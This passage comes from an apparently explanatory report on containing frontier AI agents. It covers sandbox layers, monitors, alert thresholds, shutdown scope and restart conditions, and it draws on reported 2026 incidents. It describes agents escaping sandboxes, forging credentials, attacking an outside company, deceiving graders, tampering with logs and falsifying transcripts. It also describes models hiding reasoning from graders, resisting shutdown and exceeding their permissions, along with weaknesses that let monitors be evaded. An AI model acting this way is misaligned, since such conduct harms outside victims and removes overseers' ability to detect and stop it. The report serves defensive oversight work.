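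1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Now suppose that there is also a shared fault that defeats all three layers one time in 50. It might be a single administrator's password that controls every layer. The rest of the time, the layers fail separately as before. The chance that all three fail is then

1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000) = 0.02098,

or about one time in 48. The operator has the same three layers but is about 21 times as likely to lose all of them, and the shared fault accounts for more than 95% of that risk.

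If a fourth layer also failed one time in ten and were vulnerable to the same shared fault, it would reduce the chance of a complete failure only from one in 48 to one in 50. Making the shared fault half as likely instead would reduce it to one in 91. An operator with several layers should therefore usually look for what those layers have in common before adding another.

Faults shared by several safeguards can be hard to spot because they need not be technical. In Anthropic's July incidents, the network setting and the instructions to the model should have been separate safeguards, but both depended on the mistaken belief that the environment had no internet access. A connection check by someone who did not share that belief would have been a more independent safeguard than either.

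The figure of one in 1,000 is also based on the layers failing at random. An agent that is trying to get out searches for a flaw, and once it finds one, it can usually exploit it every time. If agents can share their discoveries, only one of them has to find the flaw. The figure is therefore optimistic for a capable agent, even if the layers are independent.

It is therefore useful to test each layer as if the one before it had already failed. Testers can start with full control of a sandbox and see whether the cluster's firewall stops them, then start with control of a shared service and try again. OpenAI says it designed its new architecture on the assumption that a job, service or computer could be compromised. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, presents the sandbox as the main protection during research and adds tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring once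 staff begin to use a model internally.

### Judging isolation from outside

So far, outsiders have mostly relied on the companies' own descriptions. These explain what a boundary is supposed to do, and OpenAI believed before July that its boundary worked. The number of published incidents is also a poor guide, because an operator with no known escapes may have good isolation or poor records. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes similar to the published ones may have happened over the summer.

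An auditor with access to the system could do better by testing the isolation. The simplest test is to run a program in the sandbox that tries to send a message to a computer the auditor controls, both directly and through each service the sandbox can reach. The isolation has failed if the message arrives, but if it doesn't, the auditor knows only that those attempts failed. Confidence in the isolation then depends on how long the testers tried, how capable their AI systems were and whether they also started from inside a compromised service. An auditor should also ask for the full list of services the sandbox can reach, the names of those who can change the network rules, and traffic logs from equipment the research team does not control.

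OpenAI's October announcement is more useful to outsiders than its August plan because it includes weaknesses that the company's own agents found. A red-team report with no findings would be harder to interpret, since either the boundary could be strong or the attack could be weak. However, this was not an independent test, because OpenAI built the boundary, ran the attack and decided what to publish.

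In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed a more systematic kind of evidence. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. For isolation, a safety case would have to explain why each path to the internet is closed and give the supporting evidence, so that an outsider could challenge a particular step. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

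People disagree about who should do the checking. The US agencies recommend independent external auditors. Critics cited by Johnson object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established security firms. A security firm knows how intruders move through a network, while METR and Redwood have more experience of how models behave when they are stuck on a task. Common standards would make auditors' verdicts easier to compare. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

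Any verdict also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI warns that accidental gaps often appear through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so an audit in March is weak evidence about a test in June. Anthropic's rule that partners verify the sandbox before every evaluation could help if the partners keep the results. An outsider could then ask for the record of the check before a particular run, which would show who made the check, what they tried to reach and whether anything responded.

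## Detecting behaviour that should trigger a cut-off

An operator can check a sandbox before every run and still miss a flaw, so someone also has to monitor the agent while it runs. Signs of trouble can appear in the network and computers around the agent, in its actions, and in its reasoning trace. How early staff see a sign matters as much as how clear it is, because they may be able to stop a break-in if they are alerted in its first minutes, but a review a month later can only establish what happened.

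### Network traffic, accounts and tripwires

Network equipment can log the destination and volume of an agent's traffic, and can raise an alert within minutes if the agent contacts a destination off the allowlist or sends out far more data than usual. Monitoring volume is a good way to spot someone copying model weights, since the files can run to several terabytes. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which would make such a theft slower and easier to notice. A stolen password would be too small to stand out. Traffic through an approved service may also look normal, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a service, a package store they had permission to use. These logs also reveal little about purpose, because fetching a missing library and fetching a hacking tool both appear as downloads.

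According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the alert that finally led the company to its agents came from a security tool that detected unusual identity-related requests linked to the package store's internal accounts. Alerts like this can be almost immediate, but only if the misuse looks unusual. The agents had forged administrator credentials for the store on 13 July, six days before this alert. A forged or stolen credential works like a real one, so the log may show only a valid login. The log also doesn't show how the agent got a password, which it may have stolen or found in a folder that its user told it to read.

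Hugging Face noticed the same intrusion sooner. Its detection system uses a language model to sort through security data, and the company says it found the break-in by correlating several signals. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password or a file, that alerts staff as soon as anyone uses it. No legitimate task requires the decoy, so false alarms should be rare. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems but gave no results for them in August. A tripwire catches only an agent that finds the decoy and mistakes it for real. It cannot distinguish an agent that is planning an attack from one that tries every password it finds because its own has stopped working.

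### Actions and reasoning traces

A monitor needs a description of the task to judge whether an action falls outside it. The date-fixing agent may edit the code that handles dates and run the program's tests. Its task doesn't require creating an administrator account, so a monitor can flag that action within seconds without working out why the agent did it. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitor a description of what each exercise allows, so that the monitor can alert a person and end the run when the model exceeds those limits.

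An agent's actions alone often don't show its motive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee had given an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff discovered them only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but the company has no record that could confirm this.

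Reasoning traces can fill some of that gap, and they sometimes reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that its actions were "potentially outside intended scope", a remark that no network log would have contained. OpenAI already used monitors to read reasoning traces from many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on the hacking tests.

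OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result is good evidence that they can recognise an attack their developers have studied, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a new one. OpenAI did not say alongside this claim how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised that week.

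Paging the security team might not have stopped the agents either, since the on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI has since required reasoning monitors for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying.

### Blocking an action before it runs

An agent that can issue a command every few seconds can issue hundreds in half an hour. Before its July incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It has since built a classifier, a model that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable, to check each action the agent requests before the sandbox carries it out. If the classifier detects aggressive probing of the test environment, an attempt to escape it or unexpected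 internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The action therefore never happens, even if nobody is awake to stop it. But a false alarm is more disruptive than one from an ordinary monitor, because it ends a harmless run.

OpenAI has a similar tool for customers of its coding agent, in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. In a preliminary test, also done in hindsight, OpenAI tried the reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

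Blocking may not always stop a capable model. In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, could probably get past at least one of the safeguards (sandboxes or an older kind of blocking classifier) on the company's most autonomous internal agents. The model had already got past earlier versions of these safeguards for harmless purposes.

If a model loses reward during training every time the classifier stops it, it may learn to misbehave without setting off the classifier. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive. At the end of August, it was still holding back some high-risk training environments until an updated classifier was ready.

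### Reviewing records afterwards

A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack, and checking each step separately may miss it. This is one reason Anthropic plans to keep customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models. According to ai.rud.is, the company has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together.

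Later review can also uncover trends that no single alert would reveal. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. An operator who knew this in time could have stopped the training run before any agent attacked an outside company.

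AI has made such reviews much faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

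A review depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs while trying to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done in the company's own July incidents. Operators cannot count on that, so they have to keep logs where the agent cannot write to them.

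Investigators can also miss things. The Next Web reports that, after OpenAI's disclosures, researchers said the company's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

### How well monitors perform

Developers usually test a monitor by giving it records of simulated attacks and counting how many it flags. In the best-known results, reported by Axios, Anthropic's monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and caught only eight every time. Axios also gives an overall catch rate of 50%, which must be the share of attacks caught at least once. If each attack went through ten trials, the average catch rate in a single trial was between 23% and 47%.

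Axios's figures do not appear in the monitoring appendix of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. The appendix lists four tests, none with 40 attacks and all with much better results, so Axios may have drawn on a different experiment. The newer figures Anthropic published in April with Mythos Preview are more informative because they include attacks by someone who was trying to beat the monitor.

| Risk report | Simulated attack or real record | Caught |
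|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Subtle attacks in computer-generated records | 91% of 187 |
| Opus 4.6 | Simple attacks supplied by AISI | 100% of 37 |
| Opus 4.6 | Attacks supplied by other outside researchers | 98% of 46 |
| Opus 4.6 | Real records edited to include an attack | 5 of 5 |
| Mythos Preview | Computer-generated records of dangerous behaviour | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | Attacks staged by people in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
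| Mythos Preview | Real records of reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| Mythos Preview | The best attack strategy METR's tester found | About 0% |

The perfect scores on five records are weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only 55% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20. The final row comes from a METR staff member who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Most of the tester's less elaborate strategies failed against the updated monitor, but the best one almost always worked. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview could not reliably have exploited such weaknesses, but admits that its protection depends significantly on the model not knowing about them.

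The updated monitor caught more attacks than its predecessor in most of the tests, but it also flagged more ordinary internal traffic (1%, up from 0.3%). On one set of hard cases, it caught 87% of attacks, but only 63% when the records were much longer.

At Anthropic, a flag has to pass through a filter before a person sees it, so an attack can be detected and still go unseen. In April the filter discarded 95% of flags from the main monitor, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Anthropic tested this stage by adding the five staged attacks to a day's traffic, and four passed through the filter. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter was designed to select more serious kinds of harm.

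GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders need more than the monitor's catch rate to judge a monitoring system. The research institute wants companies to publish how much activity they monitor, how many simulated attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long the process takes. It also gives little weight to OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, since employees may notice only the obvious ones.

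Limited coverage may be the biggest weakness in monitoring. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read everything from some common coding tools but only 0.02% of the least-watched traffic. The hacking incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all took place in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if sampling is random, an agent could make about 350 exchanges before the chance that a monitor had read any of them reached 50%. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most of the remaining internal use of agents built on its leading models.

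The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors read half of all activity, catch 90% of the attacks they read, and pass their flags to a filter that keeps 80% of the real ones. The chance that a given attack reaches a reviewer is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

Anthropic's reply to such worries is that a model inclined to do harm would probably try more than once. Three attempts would raise the chance of catching at least one to 74% if each had an independent chance of detection. But an agent that has found a blind spot can use it for all three attempts, and in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, catching a later attempt would be too late if an earlier one had succeeded.

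### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose agents carry out a million runs, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would catch nine harmful runs and raise about 1,000 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they are favourable to the monitor.

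Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts, or one in 112, come from harmful runs. If every alert automatically shut down a run, the operator would stop about 1,000 harmless runs along with the nine harmful ones, and would still miss one harmful run.

If a second check removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the real alerts, about 50 false alarms and seven real alerts remain. A person can read those 57 records, and about one in eight will be a real alert. But the system now misses three of the ten harmful runs.

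Rarity also affects the reviewers. Anthropic's coding agent usually asks an employee for approval before running a command that is not on the employee's approved list. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic says this check seems weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It attributes this to reviewers no longer being careful, because almost none of the commands they see are malicious.

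In hacking tests, a much larger share of alerts would be real. In AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs included actions beyond the permitted limits. The same hypothetical monitor would catch nine of them and raise about 0.1 false alarms on average, so almost every alert would be real. In practice it would make more mistakes, because permitted hacking exercises look a lot like real attacks. But even if the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless runs, nine out of about 20 alerts would be real. Automatic blocking is therefore much easier to justify in a hacking test than in everyday coding work, even with the same monitor.

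### What reasoning traces leave out

A trace that contains a plan to break into a company is a good reason to raise an alert, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because models do not write down everything that affects what they do.

Researchers can partly check this with interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that these tools found Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, although it did not write down its suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a more worrying episode during training. The model worked out internally how to disguise its actions from the program grading it, and left this out of its written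 reasoning. Anthropic noted that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

Training can make reasoning traces less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Developers try to avoid rewarding the traces, but Anthropic discovered before its overhaul in April that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. It attributed the problem to several configuration errors and added technical safeguards.

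A monitor can also misread a complete trace. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads only what the model writes, caught 96% of attacks in one set of simulated conversations but only 72% of artificial reasoning passages about high-stakes misconduct. It sometimes missed passages where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Such passages may not justify a cut-off, since nothing has happened, but Anthropic would like to know about them.

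A trace may also record a belief that the model has convinced itself is true. Mythos 5 may have done this when it wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

Every method described here is less reliable when models can recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, developers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made this one of its main criticisms of the case for Opus 4.6. METR expected models to recognise that the staged scenarios were artificial, and it was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR still agreed that the risk of the model helping to cause a catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident.

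Traces are still useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote very openly in their traces, even about their attempts to deceive the automated grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. As long as models often write down what they are planning, a monitor that reads traces will catch things that network logs don't contain. But a clean trace should not be a reason to dismiss suspicious activity in a log.

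### Choosing a trigger

The seven warning signs proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues vary widely in usefulness for this purpose. Unauthorised resource acquisition leaves evidence in logs, and so does some self-preserving behaviour, such as disabling a shutdown script. Manipulation, which they define to include working with other AI systems to get around human control, may be visible in messages between agents. Staff can often detect deception by comparing an agent's account of its work with the log, but this takes longer.

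The others, including scheming, are poor triggers for an emergency cut-off. Goal misgeneralisation means a model skilfully pursues the wrong aim in a situation its training did not cover, and drift means its behaviour gradually gets worse. An operator would normally need to compare many runs to recognise either.

The same framework has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. At level 3, similar incidents recur across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

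The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. The agents took credentials, coordinated with each other against the rules, tried to deceive a grader and did measurable harm to an outside company. Those are features of level 4, but the attack began in a controlled test, which would suggest level 1. The levels are more useful to a government tracking the general risk than to an engineer watching one agent, who cannot wait to see whether the same behaviour appears elsewhere.

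OpenAI's new alert system gives the engineer a simpler criterion. A violation of a critical security boundary triggers one of the system's most severe alerts, which pages staff at any hour, regardless of the agent's apparent intent.

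## Deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In June, an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to agents that were using the package store as a message board, and the staff let the test continue. Unless a government steps in, the operator decides whether to stop an agent. The operator needs to settle in advance who may stop a run, on what evidence and how quickly, and who may restart it.

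### Who decides, and how soon

OpenAI had a general plan before the Hugging Face incident. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, outlines how staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the right teams, which then investigate and contain it. The published outline gives no deadline for stopping a system, although the internal plan may have been more specific.

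At OpenAI, a severe alert now pages the safety, security and research teams, who can end the experiment straight away. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This means that when responders are unsure, someone has to justify letting the run continue, which nobody had to do in June. The June responders could hardly have called their alert false, given what they had found. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and in late August OpenAI was still working out how severe to rate each behaviour.

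The agent may also have more than 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If both steps take the full time, the agent can keep working for an hour after detection.

OpenAI's technical report lists several decisions that need a clear owner, including pausing a run, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart, but it does not name the people or roles responsible. There is a good case for requiring stricter approval to restart a run than to stop one, because a mistaken restart can put a dangerous agent back on the network, while a mistaken stop usually just wastes time. An operator could therefore let any responder on duty stop a run but require approval from someone outside the project to restart it.

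### Automatic action and human judgement

Agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the first internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC. By 05:04, working credentials were on their message board, where other agents could use them. A team paged at 04:38 that took the full 30 minutes to pause the run would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading.

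This is the main argument for automatic shutdown. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but it gave no completion date in its August announcement. In the meantime, it is building a system that will end a test if the people the system pages do not respond within a short time. It has already automated some smaller stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra, the first model it placed in its highest category of hacking ability.

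The same announcement warns that these monitors may stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. Suppose an agent is helping a hospital restore its computers after a ransomware attack. It uses administrator passwords and changes settings on many machines, as an attacker would. An automatic stop could keep the hospital offline longer, whereas someone who knew about the job could recognise the activity as legitimate. If an automatic switch is predictable, attackers may also be able to shut down a useful agent by imitating the behaviour that triggers the switch.

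People also make mistakes. The team running a test wants results, and reviewers who have seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the next one too quickly.

A compromise is to pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether it may continue. OpenAI did this for an internal model built to work alone for long periods. A monitor can pause the model's session and alert its user, who may resume it after checking that the alert was false. Letting the user decide is reasonable when the main risk is to the user's own files. If the agent may be attacking another company, someone else should decide, because the user has an interest in letting the agent finish.

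### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple calculation with made-up figures shows how strong the evidence for a pause needs to be. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in lost work and would prevent $10 million of harm if the alert is real. If p is the chance that it is real, pausing pays when

p × $10,000,000 > $50,000,

so p must exceed 0.005, or 0.5%. The operator should pause even if 99 alerts in 100 are false. In the earlier example of a rare kind of attack, one alert in 112 was real, which is about 0.9% and therefore enough.

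A figure of $10 million is plausible. Experts cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, estimated that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing alone to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The threshold rises if a pause costs more or prevents less harm. It would be 10% for a large training run that costs $1 million to pause. If the agent had already done half the damage, so that a $50,000 pause could prevent only $5 million of harm, the threshold would be 1%.

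The calculation can also help an operator decide whether to check an alert before pausing. Suppose again that one alert in 112 is real, and that a person can always tell which one after a 30-minute check. Pausing immediately costs $50,000 per alert. Checking first avoids that cost for false alarms but lets a real attack continue for half an hour. If q is the share of the harm that happens in that time, the average cost per alert of checking first is

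1/112 × ($50,000 + q × $10,000,000).

This equals $50,000 when q is 0.555, so an immediate pause is better only if more than about 56% of the harm would happen during the check.

The result changes if the automatic pause is brief and easy to reverse. Suppose holding a run for the 30-minute check costs $1,000, and the operator pays for the full $50,000 pause only if the alert proves real. The brief pause is then worthwhile if as little as 1.1% of the harm would happen during the check. Brief, easily reversed pauses are therefore the best candidates for automation, while long and expensive shutdowns leave more room for human judgement.

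The hardest part is deciding whose losses to count. The operator pays for the pause, but other people may suffer most of the harm from an attack. If $9 million of the $10 million loss would fall on outsiders and the operator ignored it, the operator would wait until the chance of a real attack reached 5%, ten times the proper threshold. This is one reason to set the threshold before an incident and let outsiders see it.

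The method is also less useful for extreme harms. If a pause could prevent $10 billion of damage, the threshold would fall to one in 200,000. No current monitor can measure such a small probability, so the operator would in effect have to pause for every alert of that kind.

### From one session to the stored weights

An operator who decides to act also has to choose how much to stop. Commercial products already offer several levels. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, made by the software company MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios gives no test results.

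A developer that holds the model's weights has more options:

| What the operator stops | Main effect | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One session | One agent's current work ends | Other agents with the same problem |
| The agent's passwords | The agent loses access to those accounts | The agent, using any other access it has |
| One kind of task | Every run of a particular test or job ends | The same model working on other tasks |
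| The network | Traffic across the closed boundary ends | Damage inside the boundary |
| Every copy of a model | All the operator's work with that model ends | Other models, and programs that agents left behind |
| The stored weights | Staff can no longer restart the model without special access | Copies the operator does not control |

Even stopping one session can be harder than it seems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build software on its models, explains that the monitor checks actions while the agent continues to work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. A successful block does not confirm that everything has stopped, because the customer's software must also stop sending out actions from that conversation and must not automatically retry the blocked work. Blocking does not reverse anything the agent has already done. OpenAI also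 warns that an alert does not prove misbehaviour, and advises customers to keep the records and compare the agent's actions with what they asked it to do.

Cancelling an agent's credentials is less disruptive than stopping the agent, but it fails if the agent can get new ones. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models regained administrator rights using credentials that earlier agents had left in the package store. After an intrusion, an operator therefore has to replace both the credentials and the keys that the login system uses to issue them.

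A narrow stop makes sense if staff know only one agent is involved. A narrow stop would have done little in July. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even the most prominent coordinator sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Stopping that coordinator would have left hundreds of agents with the same tools and notes.

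An operator can end every run of a test without identifying each agent, but has to be able to find those runs. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt work across the company by agent, type of job or test. If a dangerous behavior comes from training, stopping one test is not enough, because the model may do the same thing elsewhere. The operator then also has to find the model's checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and any other models derived from it.

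### OpenAI's response, 19–29 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. The agents carried on while responders traced it to the hacking test. At 14:43 the agents stole access tokens that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a server, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account.

Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Under the new 30-minute rule, a pause would have been due at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents took the tokens. That assumes the system had classed the alert as severe and paged staff immediately, and that staff knew which runs to pause.

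In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs the agents had started and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. At 00:55 the responders deleted the administrator account created the previous afternoon. Later that day OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running anywhere in the company. It also cut off outbound access for every job in that research environment, blocked access to the package store and eventually removed the store.

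OpenAI paused more than the agents in the test. It suspended all research-cluster runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This included work unrelated to Hugging Face, but the company did not yet know how far the problem had spread.

Shutting down the model itself took longer:

| Step | Time since the alert |
|---|---|
| Responders begin stopping the hacking test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
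| OpenAI blocks the test and cuts off outbound access | About 1 day |
| Staff report the model family shut down and its weights locked | By day 4 |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and its derivatives | Day 6 |
| Staff shut down another version from the same family | Day 10 |

OpenAI does not explain what was still running between the report on 23 July and the broader stop on 25 July. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving a small amount of traffic. OpenAI does not report that this checkpoint did anything harmful.

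Ten days is a long time given that OpenAI controlled the machines, had the weights and did not need to persuade another company to act. Its agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face before the response began, but a version of the model was still available after OpenAI had completed most of its response. This timeline relies on OpenAI's own account.

AISI, by contrast, ended all its runs within an hour of its alert in July. It was running a single experiment with a known set of agents, whereas OpenAI had to find versions of a model scattered across its research systems. A developer could shorten such a search by keeping an up-to-date list of every checkpoint and derivative model, and of where each is running.

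### Preserving evidence and checking the shutdown

Switching everything off immediately can destroy evidence. A server's working memory is lost when the power goes off, and deleting a sandbox may delete the only record of what an agent did there. If responders can safely wait a few minutes, they can cut the network first, copy the memory, files and logs, and then stop the machine. If the agent is still doing serious damage inside the boundary, responders have to stop it first.

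Preserved files helped OpenAI connect its incident to Hugging Face's. Agents had stored the files on an outside service, and OpenAI arranged to preserve them before removing them from public view. If responders had deleted the files instead, they would have lost the Hugging Face credentials inside, one of the clearest links between the two investigations.

The agents' own transcripts are less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so investigators need to check them against network and server logs.

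After the operator orders a shutdown, someone has to check that it worked. A message accepting the order shows only that the system received it. Staff can compare the list of known model files with the jobs running on each cluster, then look for traffic to machines that should be idle. They also need to look for scheduled jobs and recovery programs that might restart the agent. OpenAI's block on its hacking test ended current runs and prevented new ones, which ruled out such restarts for that one test. The remaining checkpoint shows why checks must cover the whole model family and continue after the first report of success.

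### Keeping the switch out of the model's reach

In experiments since 2025, including work by Palisade Research, some AI models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, even when told to allow it.

These experiments do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but operators can design a better switch without knowing that. A stop command sent as a message works only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and obeys. Yue's email assistant kept deleting messages after she told it to stop. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. A switch that depends on the model's cooperation is therefore least reliable when the model is malfunctioning.

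A better switch acts on something the model needs, such as its control program, credentials, network connection or server. The operator also has to keep the switch's passwords and settings away from the agent. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security tool, so a control in separate software is not necessarily out of reach. Staff should test the switch on an agent that ignores every request to stop, since a test with a cooperative agent may only show that the agent follows instructions.

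Training models to stop when asked is still useful, because a cooperative agent can finish a database change cleanly or report what it has left running. The operator can ask the agent for an orderly stop by a short deadline, then use the outside switch if it is still running.

### Conditions for restarting

Fixing the flaw that investigators know about may not be enough to keep agents off the internet. After OpenAI's restart in early July, agents were back online within about a day through a different flaw. The repair had not addressed why they kept looking for a way out.

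After the July break-in, OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. To restart, work must now meet conditions that include a restricted environment, network limits, suitable instructions to the model and monitoring. OpenAI did not automatically clear lower-risk hacking tests. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, 40 days after the alert, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

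OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier restart in more detail. While staff were using the long-running internal model, it acted outside its permissions, for example by posting results to a public website after being told to post them only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

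This is better evidence than a promise that the problem is fixed, but replaying known failures gives weaker evidence about new ones. The replays also did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the model might have behaved well in some of them by chance. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had deliberately left these safeguards out of the hacking test. Approval to restart should therefore apply to a particular use of a model, with a new review if staff change its tools, network access or safeguards.

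OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result supports resuming work with Astra, but the test was a simulation, and Astra may behave differently on a live network. A cautious operator would restart with a few runs, watch them closely and expand only if the controls keep working.

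Anthropic also restarted in stages. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company briefly stopped its own tests of unreleased models and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September.

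## When copies run outside the operator's reach

OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the last known version of its research model, even though the company controlled the computers. If somebody else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer's off switch doesn't work on that copy. Someone has to find the computers it runs on and get whoever controls them to stop it.

### How copies get out

Copies usually end up outside the operator's reach through publication. Some developers post their models' weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them later. Hugging Face benefited from this in July, when it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the break-in. No outside company could switch that copy off or block its requests. A criminal who downloads the same files has the same freedom. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) add in the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness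 and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which makes a dangerous version harder to detect.

Theft has the same effect. A stolen model also runs without the developer's monitors and account checks, because those are on the developer's servers, not in the weights.

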